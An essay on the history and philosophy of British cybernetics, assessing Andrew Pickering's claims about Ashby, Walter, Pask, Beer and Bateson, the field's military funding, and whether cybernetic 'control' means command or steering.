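An orrery is a clockwork model of the solar system. Turning its handle moves each planet to where astronomers expect it to be, so anyone watching sees a predictable world. Pickering thinks a set of connected homeostats similarly demonstrates an unpredictable one. Each unit receives no information about the others except the currents they send it, and it keeps changing its own circuit until the exchange settles. He calls such a demonstration "ontological theatre". A machine can demonstrate a view of the world in this sense even if its builder never put that view into words.

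The homeostats' exchange is an example of what Pickering calls a dance of agency, a phrase he first used about physics, in which each side acts and the other responds. "Agency" here means only doing something, so objects have it as much as people do. Pickering (2023) illustrates the idea with experiments from the 1970s and 1980s that searched for free quarks (quarks are normally locked inside protons and neutrons). The physicists levitated grains of graphite, and later small steel cylinders, in a magnetic field, then applied an electric field from the side and watched how the samples moved. A charge one third the size of an electron's would have been evidence of a free quark. The samples repeatedly behaved in ways that the physicists' theories of their apparatus had not predicted, and the physicists rebuilt the apparatus in response. At one stage they got credible results by moving two metal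 plates further apart, although theory indicated that the plates should be as close together as possible.

This example narrows the apparent difference between physics and cybernetics, because physicists also cope with surprises by trying things. Pickering answers that physicists keep the stable results and use them to describe a fixed world, whereas cyberneticians display the process of trying things. But this compares the physicists' theories with the cyberneticians' machines. Among cybernetic theories, Ashby's law of requisite variety is as fixed and general as anything in physics, and he was proud that no experiment could overturn it.

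### The tortoises and Musicolour

Grey Walter built his first robot tortoises in 1948. A tortoise's light sensor turned with its front wheel, so it scanned its surroundings as it crept along. When the sensor caught a light, the steering stopped and the tortoise headed for the light. If its shell hit an obstacle, a switch closed and the tortoise pushed and turned until it was clear. The tortoise had no map of the room. Pickering (2008), in *Brains, Selves and Spirituality in the History of Cybernetics*, contrasts this with artificial intelligence research since the 1950s, which modeled the brain as representing the world and reasoning about it. For Walter and Ashby, the brain was above all an organ for acting. Pickering calls such a brain "performative", meaning that what it does comes before what it represents.

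Pickering reports that the tortoises' behaviour also surprised Walter, who built them, and that he found it impossible to understand once he had added a learning circuit called CORA. A thermostat, by contrast, responds predictably even to unexpected changes in the weather. Pickering takes Walter's experience as a discovery that a few simple parts can produce an almost endless range of behaviour.

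It is a real discovery, but it doesn't show that the world is unknowable. Walter knew how he had wired his tortoises and still could not foresee what they would do. A clearer example, also from Pickering, is a simple cellular automaton, in which a computer draws rows of black and white squares and the colour of each new square depends on the three nearest squares in the row above. Three squares can have only eight combinations of colours, so the whole rule fits in eight lines. Yet with some rules the pattern never settles into anything an observer can predict, and Pickering calls these the simplest cases he knows of Beer's exceedingly complex systems. Somebody can therefore know exactly how such a system works and still have to run it to see what happens.

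Pickering gives two meanings to Beer's phrase "exceedingly complex system". Such a system may be too complicated for anyone to understand, or it may keep changing, so that knowledge of it goes out of date. Only the second meaning describes the world itself, since the first concerns human limits. A tortoise or a manager has to proceed by trial and error in either case, so the difference hardly affects Pickering's practical advice, but it matters a good deal to his claim about ontology.

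Musicolour, a machine Gordon Pask built in the early 1950s to turn a musical performance into a light show, brought a person into the exchange. It changed its own settings according to what the performer had already played, so he couldn't rely on a fixed rule, such as a high note always producing a blue light. If he kept repeating a phrase, the machine "got bored", as Pask put it, and stopped responding until he tried something else. Pickering says that the performer could never get an overview of how sounds produced lights, and that the show was the joint product of player and machine. Nobody was sure what sort of thing Musicolour was, and Pask tried to sell it both as pure art and as an attachment for jukeboxes.

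Musicolour is a better example of coupling than the tortoises, because the person adapts as well as the machine. But Pask had decided in advance that the machine should respond less to repetition. A pianist who wanted to play the same quiet phrase for ten minutes could not get the machine to keep lighting it. Pask later designed a control system with the same tendency for the Fun Palace, a public building planned for London in the early 1960s but never built. When people settled into fixed habits there, the building would sometimes have rearranged itself to encourage new ones. Visitors could have influenced almost everything about the building except whether it should respond to their habits in this way.

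### Enframing and revealing

Pickering also explains what is special about British cybernetics with a contrast from the philosopher Martin Heidegger. Enframing means treating the world as a "standing reserve", a stock of materials for people to control according to plans they have already made. Its opposite, for Pickering, is revealing, or *poiesis*, in which people explore what the world has to offer and stay open to what they find. He simplifies Heidegger, who regarded enframing as itself a way of revealing and did not share Pickering's hopes for cybernetics.

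In his 2010 talk, Pickering claims that none of the projects he has described are examples of enframing, but his own evidence contradicts this. The same talk describes Ashby's idea of "Blitz therapy", in which a psychiatrist would give a patient LSD, hypnotise him while he was on the drug and apply electric shocks while he was hypnotised. The doctor was to stand firm while the patient went through one state after another until he reached something like normality. The patient would have had to fit a plan that somebody else had already made, and Pickering recognises that Ashby's one-sided version of adaptation could justify existing hierarchies. Walter also modelled psychiatry, driving his tortoises "mad" by training them to make contradictory responses and then "curing" them by methods he compared to shock treatment, sleep therapy and lobotomy.

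Perhaps he meant only the later projects, in which each side was supposed to adapt to the other. Even then, the pond is a doubtful example. Beer and Pask did explore nature with an open mind, trying one creature after another to see what it could do. But they had a fixed purpose, to find something that could run a factory, and a pond valued for its ability to manage a steel mill looks very much like standing reserve.

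### The Loughborough talk

In a deliberately provocative talk to the Cybernetics Society in Loughborough in the summer of 2025, Pickering explained how he arrived at his thesis. He came to cybernetics from the history of physics in the late 1990s and quickly got fed up with reading about thermostats and steam-engine governors. The books of Ashby, Walter, Beer, Pask and Bateson attracted him, and he set out to find their common essence. He now calls this a "mad project" and a mistake, because cybernetics no more has an essence than physics does, and each man was pursuing his own interests. So he made up a story about what they shared, using only some of their work. He admits that none of them stated it or even used the word "ontology", and he attributes this to the habits of the time, when philosophers asked how people know things and avoided asking what exists.

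Pickering still defends the story. He thinks it is more fundamental than any of the writings he drew it from, unites all the projects that fascinate him in one paradigm, and suggests new projects. Only the first reason bears on whether the story is true, and it is hard to test because he says the shared vision lies beneath what the cyberneticians wrote. The connection between the projects is weaker evidence than it seems, since he had picked out the work that fitted. He also cannot easily maintain both that the search for an essence was a mistake and that these projects form a single paradigm, unless the paradigm is partly his own creation. He seems fairly comfortable with that, having said as early as 2010 that his account had "a creative element" and that he had "gone native" among the people he was studying.

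Pickering spends much of the talk complaining that cyberneticians have lost interest in all this. He says their societies now concentrate on Beer's viable system model and on second-order cybernetics, and neglect the robots and artworks that once drew crowds. When he raised ontology at earlier meetings, the old guard made fun of him and claimed not to know what the word meant. He would like them to join forces with artists, Buddhists and political theorists, among others, but admits he doesn't know how to make such an alliance last.

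### The reviewers' objections

Some critics think Pickering left out whatever did not suit his thesis. Goodwin, in *Is the Network a Brain?*, reports two complaints from the historian Philip Mirowski: that the book ignores the computer, which Mirowski considers the emblem of the cybernetic worldview, and that it never mentions the economist Friedrich Hayek. Fazi (2011), in *Cybernetics in Action*, also notes the absence of computer science and suspects it was deliberate, so that Pickering could tell a history of stranger machines. The membership of the Ratio Club supports the complaint about computers. Pickering's book has chapters on only two of the club's twenty-one members, Walter and Ashby, and none on Alan Turing, a member whose work was central to the digital computer.

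Pickering acknowledges that he is selective. He has said that everyone can have their own history of cybernetics by picking out the parts they love or loathe, and he told Cosmonaut that he means only the British branch that interests him. He also accepted there that control engineering and military devices were real parts of the field's history, so it would be unfair to accuse him of hiding the rest. But his selectivity weakens the fourth step of his argument. If he chose projects because they fitted a pattern, the fact that they all fit it doesn't show how common the pattern was. A historian could find that out by choosing people by some other rule, such as membership of the Ratio Club, and counting how many worked in the way Pickering describes.

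Fazi also questions the philosophy that Pickering finds in the machines. She considers his use of "ontology" vague, since the book never discusses metaphysics and seems to describe ways of dealing with things more than what things ultimately are. His 2023 essay partly answers this by describing a world of constant activity in which some arrangements, which he calls "islands of stability", become reliable for a while. These islands explain how physics can work so well in a world that can always surprise physicists. However, any machine that works can count as an island, and any machine that fails can count as a sign of the unpredictable activity around it. The picture is therefore consistent with any outcome, so the success of a homeostat or a tortoise cannot count as evidence for it.

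She is also unconvinced by his sharp opposition between representing the world and acting in it, and suggests that computing would be a problem for it. A line of computer code, for example, both describes an operation to a programmer and makes the machine carry it out. Pickering had already softened this opposition in his 2008 paper, where he said that the cyberneticians did not deny that brains think. They treated knowledge as one part of getting along in the world, which people revise when it fails. This version is much easier to defend, but many physicists could accept it too.

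A more serious difficulty comes from Ashby, who thought the homeostat would seem spontaneous only to somebody who could not see its switches. If he was right, the machine gives no reason to think that the world itself is unknowable. The philosophical habits of the time may explain, as Pickering suggests, why the cyberneticians said nothing about ontology, but Ashby did explain what his machine showed, and his explanation differs from Pickering's. The historical evidence is stronger for a shared method than for a shared ontology. Walter's, Ashby's and Pask's machines all adjusted to what they encountered, and Beer set out to build a homeostat for a factory. Pickering infers that these men also shared a vision of the world.

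The first political objection concerns cybernetics' military origins. According to Fazi, Pickering calls this charge a "doctrine of original sin" and replies that sciences "are not tainted forever" by the circumstances of their birth. He adds that British cybernetics grew out of psychiatry. The reply about taint is reasonable, and Galison agrees with much of it. The appeal to psychiatry is weaker, because Ashby's 1958 idea of Blitz therapy shows that psychiatrists could also think in terms of command. Pickering's better evidence is Kingsley Hall, the London commune where R. D. Laing and other psychiatrists lived alongside their patients in the late 1960s without prescribing drugs or electric shocks. Laing hoped that the psychiatrists would change as well, so the project aimed at mutual adaptation, whatever happened in practice.

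Pickering thinks that Beer and his critics were both right about Chile. Beer regarded signs of trouble in a factory's figures as a cry for help, but Pickering can easily imagine managers using them as a reason for reprisals. Pickering emphasises that Beer wanted the levels of an organisation to veto each other's proposals until they found something all of them could live with. Beer's intentions leave open how a government would use the system.

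Goodwin and Mirowski raise a different political problem, that ideas about openness and self-organisation can suit the powerful well. Goodwin traces such ideas from Bateson through the Californian counterculture to the libertarian rhetoric of Silicon Valley, and cites Alexander Galloway's warning that decentralised organisations are not necessarily less repressive than hierarchies. Mirowski compares Beer with Hayek, who argued that no planner could gather the knowledge scattered among millions of people and concluded that governments should leave prices to the market. Beer also started from the limits of what any centre can know, but he went to work for a socialist government. The premise that nobody can master the economy therefore doesn't determine what a government should do.

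Pickering comes closest to an answer in the Cosmonaut interview, where he says that neoliberalism depends on treating people as rational and logical, whereas cybernetics treats them as performers. This argument may work against some economists, but Hayek made the limits of reason central to his case for markets. At Loughborough, Pickering was more modest. He said he had gone out of his way to rebut the idea that cybernetics is a science of policing, and that maybe he shouldn't have. He now follows the feminist theorist Donna Haraway, who saw the cyborg, part human and part machine, as both a product of the military and a possible way out of modern dualisms. On this view, cybernetics can serve the police or their critics. Pickering thereby concedes a good deal to the command reading, and the adaptive reading becomes a choice people can make about how to use cybernetics.

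### Acting with rivers

Pickering (2025) develops this choice in *Acting with the World*. The book's main idea is a distinction between acting on nature, which means imposing a plan on it, and acting with it, which means finding out what it tends to do and fitting in with that. Its examples include flood control on the Mississippi, Dutch projects that give rivers more room, a Japanese method of farming without ploughing, Aboriginal fire techniques and Amazonian shamanism.

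The clearest case is the Colorado River, which Pickering (2025) describes in *Cybernetics in the Anthropocene*. The Glen Canyon Dam, completed in 1963, stored water and generated electricity as its engineers had intended. It also held back sediment, so sandbanks downstream eroded and native plants and fish declined. In 1983 an emergency forced the operators to release a great deal of water, and the flood happened to rebuild some of the sandbanks for a while. The operators later began to stage floods, measuring what happened downstream and adjusting the next flood. The sandbanks kept eroding between floods, so the operators tried releasing water when heavy rain had filled two tributaries below the dam with sediment. This worked better, although they have to keep repeating it.

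Pickering compares the operators to homeostats because they send out a signal and change their own behaviour according to what comes back. He allows science a supporting role. The operators use measurements to learn how the river has changed, and they should treat models as rough guides, to be discarded when the models fail. Beer had a similar attitude to planning and spoke of plans as "continuously aborting".

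The case is good evidence that people can improve a system by experimenting on it when they cannot calculate the result in advance, but weaker evidence for a way of acting without domination. The dam still stands and generates electricity, and the operators chose the condition they wanted the river to return to. Pickering relies on the US Bureau of Reclamation, which runs the dam, for the claim that the new floods succeeded. The operators could also recover from a disappointing flood by trying a different one. Ashby had pointed out that an adaptive system must survive its failures. People who face a danger that allows only one attempt cannot learn about it by experimenting.

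Pickering makes a stronger claim about control in general, that disasters are the necessary complement of mastery over nature. One of his examples, borrowed from Bateson, is the pesticide DDT, which killed songbirds as well as insects. His examples show that control often has bad side effects, but not that it must. The vaccination campaign that eradicated smallpox was also an attempt at mastery, and it caused nothing comparable to the loss of the songbirds. Pickering concedes that antibiotics work very well, and in 2010 he said that people neither could nor should give up enframing entirely. His proposal therefore needs some way of telling when to act on the world and when to act with it. His nearest suggestion is to save acting-with for problems that scientists and engineers cannot solve by calculation, but the makers of DDT presumably thought they could solve theirs that way.

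These examples also give little support to his history. Pickering told Cosmonaut that practitioners of the approaches he was writing about do not call them cybernetic, and Aboriginal people were managing land with fire long before anyone built a homeostat. If the pattern turns up in so many places, it may well be useful, but it cannot be what distinguishes British cybernetics.

Pickering describes the floods on the Colorado as a way of finding out "what nature wants to do". Fazi had warned in 2011 that Pickering's picture of action resembled a conversation and might miss what is specifically non-human about matter. A river has tendencies, but only people have views about whether sandbanks are better than mud, and they may disagree. In the Dutch project on the Rhine, engineers moved dykes back so that farmland could absorb minor floods, and farmers now move between the floodplain and houses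 on raised platforms. This may be sensible, but someone had to decide whose land would flood.

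## Who paid for British cybernetics, and does it matter?

Pickering answers the charge of military origins partly by tracing British cybernetics to psychiatry. He also describes it as a field sustained by hobbies and odd institutional niches, with little steady support. Employment records, contracts and grant reports show that military money paid for a good deal more of British cybernetics than his account suggests, but it is much harder to show that the money changed what the cyberneticians thought.

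### The Ratio Club's war work

At least thirteen of the Ratio Club's twenty-one members spent the war on radar, gunnery or codebreaking, going by the careers Husbands and Holland describe. Nine worked on radar, including Grey Walter and the zoologist John Pringle, who ran all of Britain's airborne radar development for a time when he was barely thirty. The club's founder, John Bates, and the psychologist W. E. Hick studied how gunners follow a moving target by eye. Alan Turing and the statistician Jack Good broke codes at Bletchley Park. Most of the other eight were doctors or medical researchers.

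Britain did very little biological research for the war effort and drafted most of its biologists into radar and communications, so a proportion like thirteen out of twenty-one would probably have been normal in 1949 for a dining club of young British scientists on almost any subject. To connect the war work with cybernetics in particular, a historian would have to compare biologists who had worked on radar with those who had not, and see which group took up cybernetics more often. Bates also chose the members from his own network of friends, and admitted that this made the list somewhat arbitrary. He had worked on gunnery himself, so he was likely to know other people who had done similar work.

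Bates's explanation is better evidence than the count. In a 1952 draft article, he wrote that Wiener's ideas had been "common knowledge to many workers in biology" who had dealt with engineers during the war. A biologist who had worked on radar could think of a radar set as an artificial sense organ, and then ask how an eye picks out a signal from noise.

By the time the club met, most members had civilian employers, but Good worked for British Intelligence, and Albert Uttley and Philip Woodward worked at the Telecommunications Research Establishment in Malvern, the main military laboratory for radar. None of these employers paid for the club, so this part of British cybernetics really was a hobby. Members paid about five shillings an evening, plus drinks. Walter struggled to afford the train fare from Bristol, and Woodward had to use annual leave to attend. In late 1951 at least half the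 members missed three meetings in a row, and Bates blamed the expense and inconvenience.

Williams (2024) argues in an Oxford doctoral thesis, *A serendipity of mavericks*, that the Ratio Club was the most visible part of British cybernetics but neither the whole of it nor its most significant part. Its members did dominate information theory for a while, writing 14 of the 22 full papers published from the first London symposium on the subject in 1950. But Beer and Pask never belonged, and Bates remarked at the first meeting that the club had no sociologists and no northerners. If Williams is right, we cannot infer how British cybernetics as a whole was financed from the thirteen war workers or the unpaid evenings.

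### Craik and MacKay

Bates's notes for that first meeting include the words "No Craik", underlined three times. Kenneth Craik was a Scottish psychologist who spent the war studying how people operate and service artillery. He died in a traffic accident on the last day of the war in Europe, aged 31. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), he argued that the mind builds small-scale models of reality and uses them to try out actions in advance. Walter said wartime conversations with Craik gave him the original idea for his tortoises.

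Craik's paper on the human operator in control systems, which Bates and Hick helped to edit after his death, clearly came out of gunnery. All three men had worked on visual tracking and tank controls, and the paper treats a person as one part of a machine. American fire-control engineers with the same practical problem had reached much the same view. It is less clear that Craik's book came out of gunnery. He published it in the middle of his artillery work, but he had turned from philosophy to psychology in 1936 to study the mind by experiment rather than introspection, and the book continues that argument.

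Craik's idea also appealed to Ashby, a psychiatrist, who wrote to him in 1944 and suggested replacing the vague word "model" with the mathematical term "isomorphism". Ashby predicted that isomorphism would be as important in psychology as velocity is in physics. The term reappeared in 1970, in the abstract of the paper that presented his and Conant's theorem about regulators and models.

Government employment certainly affected who could read Craik. *Warren McCulloch and the British Cyberneticians* (Husbands and Holland, 2012) describes McCulloch telling a London audience in 1949 that Craik's work, apart from "his little book", was buried in government reports. McCulloch urged his listeners to collect and publish the work, but the collection did not appear until 1966.

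Donald MacKay, a physicist in the club, described how war work shaped his career. He had designed "artificial sense organs for naval gun-directors", the instruments that aim a warship's guns, and had worked on circuits that simulated the outside world to guide ships, aircraft and missiles. After the war he heard people compare the brain to a computer. He was sure the brain was not a digital computer and doubted it was an analogue one in the usual sense, so he began to wonder what kind of system it was. He called this the start of his "slippery slope into brain research".

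MacKay therefore took his question and some of his tools from gunnery, but its influence is harder to find in his answers. At the club he argued that Shannon's measure of information was too narrow, and he developed his own theory to take account of context and meaning.

### Ashby's hospital

Ashby's main idea was in print before the war could have had much effect on it. According to Husbands and Holland, he proposed in 1940 that the nervous system corrects itself by negative feedback, three years before Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow. The theory also did not depend on the military surplus parts in the homeostat. In November 1946 Turing advised Ashby to model his ideas on the ACE, a digital computer Turing was helping to design, instead of building a special machine. Ashby's notebooks show that he thought this would work, but the ACE fell behind schedule and he finished the homeostat first.

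Ashby's job at Barnwood House, a mental hospital in Gloucester, does not make his work gentler than MacKay's, because British psychiatrists in the 1940s treated some patients with electric shocks strong enough to cause convulsions, and others with lobotomy, an operation that cuts connections in the frontal lobes. Bates arranged the club's first meeting around a visit by McCulloch, who had come to London for a symposium on psychosurgery and other physical treatments. Walter Freeman, an American enthusiast for lobotomy, was there too. The psychiatrist Turner McLardy, McCulloch's host, later spoke to the club about recent research into surgical procedures.

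Ashby's proposal for Blitz therapy, which combined drugs, hypnosis and shocks, belongs in this setting. It came ten years after the homeostat, so it is evidence of how Ashby applied his theory to psychiatry, not of where the theory came from. Shock treatment is older than the homeostat, and seeing its effects may have made the idea of a search set off by a disturbance more attractive to him. But Ashby chose to have the doctor stand firm while only the patient adapted, which nothing in the theory required.

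His interests also went well beyond his job. In 1950 he circulated a list of 28 topics for the club to discuss. None was about weapons, and the only one plainly about illness was how far "the abnormalities of brains and machines" could be explained in the same terms. Other topics included how insects communicate and how cybernetics might improve the Civil Service.

Walter's work in Bristol shows how far an employee could depart from his superior's views. F. L. Golla directed the Burden Neurological Institute, where Walter built the tortoises. At the 1949 symposium, Golla doubted that anyone could explain neuroses mechanically, because living beings could "objectify themselves" and no machine ever could. Walter, meanwhile, was watching a tortoise twitch and flicker in front of a mirror as it reacted to its own light, and he wrote that such behaviour in an animal "might be accepted as evidence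 of some degree of self-awareness".

### Pask's contracts

Pask worked through a company, System Research Ltd, and many of his clients appear in *Gordon Pask Publications* (2023), a bibliography that gives contract details. The table shows some of the work he reported on, with the dates of the reports.

| Dates | Paid for by | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1959–60 | US Navy, through the University of Illinois | Self-organising systems |
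| 1961–65 | US Air Force | Teaching machines that alter their own criteria for adapting |
| 1962–65 | US Air Force | Learning and perception |
| 1963–65 | US Army | Group decisions under stress and overload |
| 1970 | Road Research Laboratory | Strategies for learner drivers |
| 1970 | Department of Employment | Training in office skills |
| 1970–82 | Social Science Research Council | Styles and strategies of learning |
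| 1971 | North Thames Gas Board | Predicting the responses of household customers |
| 1975–77 | US Air Force | Learning strategies in engineering design |

Every research contract the bibliography identifies from the first half of the 1960s was with the American military, though it does not give the sums. Pickering's description of hobbies and niches does not fit this very well, since Pask had found customers for his research.

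However, Pask's main idea, a machine that adapts to its user, does not seem to have come from the military contracts. It goes back to Musicolour, his light show of the early 1950s, and he published an article on a teaching machine for radar operators in April 1957, before any of the American contracts on the list. In 1967 he presented a NATO symposium with a model of learning that, like Musicolour, could get bored, an idea that seems to have passed from the light show into his military work. He was also writing proposals for a cybernetic theatre in 1964, while working for the Army and Air Force.

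The Army contract is the most interesting. Making group decisions under stress and overload is a military problem, but according to the title of the reports, Pask studied participants "permitted to function as self-organising systems". The Army was paying to find out how people perform when they arrange their own work. An army may well want soldiers who can do that when their orders fail to arrive, so an interest in self-organisation does not prove that a project had no military purpose.

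Pask's later work was developed partly with civilian money and then used to train British naval officers. In the 1970s he developed Conversation Theory, an account of how people learn and come to share an understanding by talking with each other, and THOUGHTSTICKER, a computer program based on it. The Social Science Research Council was one of his main backers at the time. In 1982 PANGARO Incorporated, a firm run by Pangaro, who had written a paper with Pask, became a contractor for the Ministry of Defence. The firm's *Brief History* describes how it used THOUGHTSTICKER to train people in naval command and control. A trainee first studied the vessels and their sonar. He then learned tactics, such as escaping a contact by moving at right angles to its bearing at full speed, and tried them in a simulated submarine battle. The program could choose the next topic to suit his interests or let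 him choose.

### Beer, the army and steel

Beer was in the army from 1944 to 1949 and then went into the steel industry, according to the historian David Edgerton in an interview, The Santiago Boys' *David Edgerton*. Operational research, the study of how to make better use of existing weapons and forces rather than invent new ones, also moved from the military into industry. It began alongside British radar and spread to naval convoys, bombing and aircraft maintenance. After the war, industries such as steel and coal hired people to apply it to production.

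The military origins of operational research did not determine its politics. The crystallographer J. D. Bernal, who was close to the British Communist Party, thought it could help plan a socialist economy by providing a form of calculation to replace market prices. Edgerton calls most British operational research narrow and technical.

He also suggests some ancestors for the Cybersyn control room that Beer designed in Chile. They include the rooms from which the RAF directed its fighters during the Battle of Britain, but he adds that those rooms were modelled on the control rooms of power stations. Anyone who calls Cybersyn's room military because of the RAF has to explain why they trace its ancestry back that far but not one step further, to electricity supply.

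Beer's job in the steel industry can explain why he wanted to control a factory, and his company had good reasons to let him simulate the management of a rolling mill. The job doesn't explain why he thought a leech might help control a factory. He did that part of the research at home, at night, which is the kind of work Pickering has in mind. Edgerton agrees that British science had room for outsiders, and mentions Peter Mitchell, who won a Nobel Prize in chemistry for research he did in his country house.

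### The Air Force in Illinois

Ashby later became a professor at the University of Illinois, where he worked with Heinz von Foerster's Biological Computer Laboratory, which the US Air Force helped fund. *Information Sciences 1965* (Swanson, 1966), the annual report of an Air Force research programme, lists three of Ashby's papers under the laboratory's grant. The programme spent about a million dollars a year, and some of its grants were as small as $25,000.

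One of the laboratory's projects simulated 256 networks, each with 100 identical elements connected at random. Ashby had struggled for years with DAMS, a single machine of this kind, but a computer could work through every case. The researchers found that a network's behaviour depended strongly on what its elements did and surprisingly little on how they were connected. Military money made the investigation more thorough, but Ashby had been asking about randomly connected systems since at least 1944. The same grant supported a comparison of English, French and German dictionaries and an analysis of the sounds of musical instruments.

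The Air Force expected this funding to serve military purposes. Swanson described the programme's mission as helping to ensure "the timely impact of information science on the future operational Air Force". She hoped for machines that people could send into hostile environments and trust to report back only what mattered. Research can look abstract or even playful and still be part of a military plan, so Pickering's defenders cannot use those qualities to prove that its sponsors were harmless.

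### Did the money shape the theories?

To show that a patron shaped a theory, a historian would need evidence beyond the funding itself. The idea should appear after the funding began and be absent from the researcher's work for other clients. Letters in which the patron asked for the idea, or refused to fund an alternative, would be stronger evidence. Otherwise, the patron may have chosen researchers who already thought along useful lines. That choice can determine which theories flourish without changing their content.

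Some of the British work passes this test, at least in part. Craik's paper on the human operator passes because its problem came from gunnery. So does an apparatus that Uttley's group showed the Ratio Club at Malvern in 1955. The operator watched a moving dot on a screen and used a joystick to make a second dot follow it, which is roughly what a gunner does. Pask's Army contract passes on its subject but not on its method. Ashby's theory of adaptation fails because it came too early, and so does Pask's notion of a machine that gets bored.

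Bates's career allows a comparison between patrons. The Archives Hub catalogue *Papers of: Bates, John A.V.* records that he worked on gunnery and tank controls for the Ministry of Supply during the war and joined the staff of the Medical Research Council in 1946. There he studied electrical activity in the brain during voluntary movement, and later Parkinson's disease. Under both employers he was interested in how people control their movements, but the change of employer affected whom the research was meant to help.

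Even when military work did shape a theory, the theory need not be about command. Horace Barlow, a physiologist who studied vision, learned much of his information theory at the Ratio Club from Woodward, who had developed his mathematics for radar. Barlow came to see the frog's retina as a filter that passes on useful information, with some cells specialised for detecting flies. He later suggested that the nervous system repeatedly recodes its messages to remove redundancy. Husbands and Holland make a good case that radar research influenced the content of these ideas through Woodward, but the ideas don't involve orders or obedience. The argument from patronage to command, like Galison's argument from origins, therefore also needs evidence that the borrowed idea is about command.

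Swanson's report describes a project at Michigan State University in which William Kilmer was investigating a "command and control automaton". He based it on the reticular formation, a network of cells in the brain stem. The report calls this network "a command and control center par excellence", because it takes in information from all the senses and commits the whole animal to a course of action in a fraction of a second. This description applies the vocabulary of Kilmer's funder, the Air Force, to the brain. However, Swanson says in her introduction that the researchers usually supplied only the highlights of their findings and that she wrote the rest. Kilmer may have thought of the brain stem in military terms, or the phrase may have come from Swanson, the official who had to justify his funding to the Air Force.

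## Does control in cybernetic writing mean command or steering?

Swanson's phrase "command and control" joins two words that often mean the same thing in ordinary English. For example, a government that controls the press tells editors what to leave out. In cybernetics, control means holding to a goal despite disturbances, which need not involve giving orders. The field's name seems to fit this milder sense better, since a steersman copes with winds and currents he cannot command.

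### From the helm to the steam engine

The Greek word for steersman, *kybernetes*, had political uses long before it had mechanical ones. According to Heylighen and Joslyn, both Plato and the nineteenth-century French physicist Ampère thought of cybernetics as the science of effective government. The word also passed through Latin to become the English "governor". In 1789 James Watt used that name for a device that kept his steam engine at a steady speed. Two weights spun with the engine, swinging outwards to reduce the steam when it ran too fast and dropping to let more in when it slowed.

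Wiener and his colleagues chose the name "cybernetics" in the summer of 1947 because every existing term was too closely tied to one of the disciplines involved. Wiener's two reasons for the name concerned feedback in machines, not governing people. He wanted it to honour the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, whose 1868 article on governors he considered the first significant paper on feedback. He also had in mind the steering engines of ships, which were among the earliest and best-developed feedback machines.

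But a steering engine follows commands very closely. The helmsman turns a wheel, and the engine moves the tiller, the lever that turns the rudder. The steam valves open when the positions of the wheel and tiller differ, and the tiller's movement closes them once they match. If something holds the tiller back, the valves admit more steam and the engine pushes harder. The rudder therefore follows the wheel almost regardless of load.

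Steering can serve a commander well, so we can't infer the politics of cybernetics from its etymology. The helmsman may be under orders too. He turns the wheel to hold a course the captain set, and the captain may be heading for a port the ship's owner chose. The better the engine and the helmsman correct for the sea, the more reliably the owner gets what he wants.

### How Wiener, Ashby and Beer used the word

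Wiener described feedback as a way to make a motion "follow a given pattern", but he did not specify who gives the pattern. In his example of picking up a pencil, a person decides to pick it up but does not decide which muscles to contract, and few people could name them. The person sets the goal and continual correction brings the hand to the pencil, so the example contains something like an order as well as steering. Wiener's later comparison of controlling messages to the imperative mood suggests that he did not mean to exclude command.

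Ashby called cybernetics "the art of steersmanship", but he defined its main terms more exactly. In his account, a regulator stops the variety in the disturbances from reaching the essential variables. He imagined choosing between two water baths by testing each for a day and comparing their temperature records. The better bath has the flatter record, from which one can learn almost nothing about the heat and cold that reached it. Similarly, passengers on a plane with a good automatic pilot cannot tell whether it is gusty outside, and a skilled provider's family may not notice that times are hard.

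When Ashby added a controller whom the regulator, R, must obey, he concluded that "perfect regulation of the outcome by R makes possible a complete control". His account also implies, though he did not say so, that people who are well protected from disturbances lose some of the information they would need to judge whoever is protecting them. For example, if a pilot flies through a storm to save fuel but keeps the plane level, his passengers have no reason to object.

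One of Ashby's exercises shows that the difference between giving an order and moving a rudder matters little to his mathematics. A ship's telegraph can send the engine room one of nine speeds, at most once every five seconds, and the wheel can set one of fifty rudder positions every second. The telegraph carries up to 0.6 bits a second and the wheel 5.6. The telegraph gives instructions to men and the wheel moves a piece of metal, but the calculation adds their rates to get a limit of about 6.3 bits a second on the disturbances that the ship can fully counter.

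Beer linked control to authority more openly. The web page *Beer's ideas* quotes him as saying, "If cybernetics is the science of control, management is the profession of control." He also wrote of "intrinsic control", a subject of his address at the University of Valladolid, *What is cybernetics?* (Beer, 2002). Pickering quotes an illustration from Beer's last public speech, given the month after the 11 September 2001 attacks. A large man charges at a judo expert, who throws him into a corner, where the large man is "destroyed by his own strength". Pickering explains that the large man stood for the United States and the judo expert for al-Qaeda.

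The control is intrinsic because the attacker supplies most of the force. The expert works with the attacker's momentum instead of opposing it, much as Pickering recommends working with the tendencies of a river. But the attacker has not agreed to be thrown, and the expert alone decides where he lands. Control can therefore be intrinsic and still defeat the purposes of the person it acts on. Ulrich relies on a similar distinction when he complains that Beer's organisations could run themselves without choosing their own purposes.

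### Bateson's argument against one-sided control

Gregory Bateson went further than any of them. His essay on alcoholism, *The Cybernetics of "Self"*, begins by claiming that cybernetics requires a new understanding of power, and argues that no part of a feedback circuit can have one-sided control over the whole or over any other part. He thought even the name "governor" was misleading. Watt's device changes the supply of steam, but in response to the engine's speed, which depends on the load, the fire and the governor's own earlier adjustments. The engine and the governor therefore act on each other.

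Bateson applied this to alcoholics who try to stop drinking by self-control. Such a person treats one part of himself as the commander of the rest, although that part belongs to the same circuit. The first step of Alcoholics Anonymous requires him to admit that he is powerless over alcohol. Bateson wrote that many alcoholics can accept this only in the remorse after a binge, and that after a short time sober they go back to fighting temptation with willpower. He thought the organisation's theology closely matched the cybernetic view of the mind.

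Bateson was right that each part of a circuit depends on the others, but this does not make their influence equal. Suppose a mill owner adjusts his governor so that the engine runs at 60 revolutions a minute instead of 50. The engine has no comparable way of adjusting the owner. Bateson could correctly reply that the owner belongs to a larger circuit, because he will slow the engine down if it breaks or burns too much coal. But the owner can change the engine's speed in a minute, while the engine can affect his decisions only through breakdowns and bills. If one-sided control means control by someone whom nothing can affect, even dictators have never had it, so denying that it exists does not rule out ordinary command.

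Elsewhere in *Steps to an Ecology of Mind*, Bateson (1972) gives a more useful account of command between people. He considers a sequence in which A acts, B responds and A acts again. A dominates B if both see A's first act as setting conditions for reward or punishment, B's response as obedience, and A's second act as reinforcement. But if they see the first act as a sign of weakness, the response as help and the second act as an acknowledgement, A depends on B. Bateson observes that a command "can closely resemble a cry for 'help.'" A captain who shouts "Hard to port!" as his ship nears the rocks might be giving an order or begging to be saved, and someone who recorded only the shout and the rudder's movement could not tell which.

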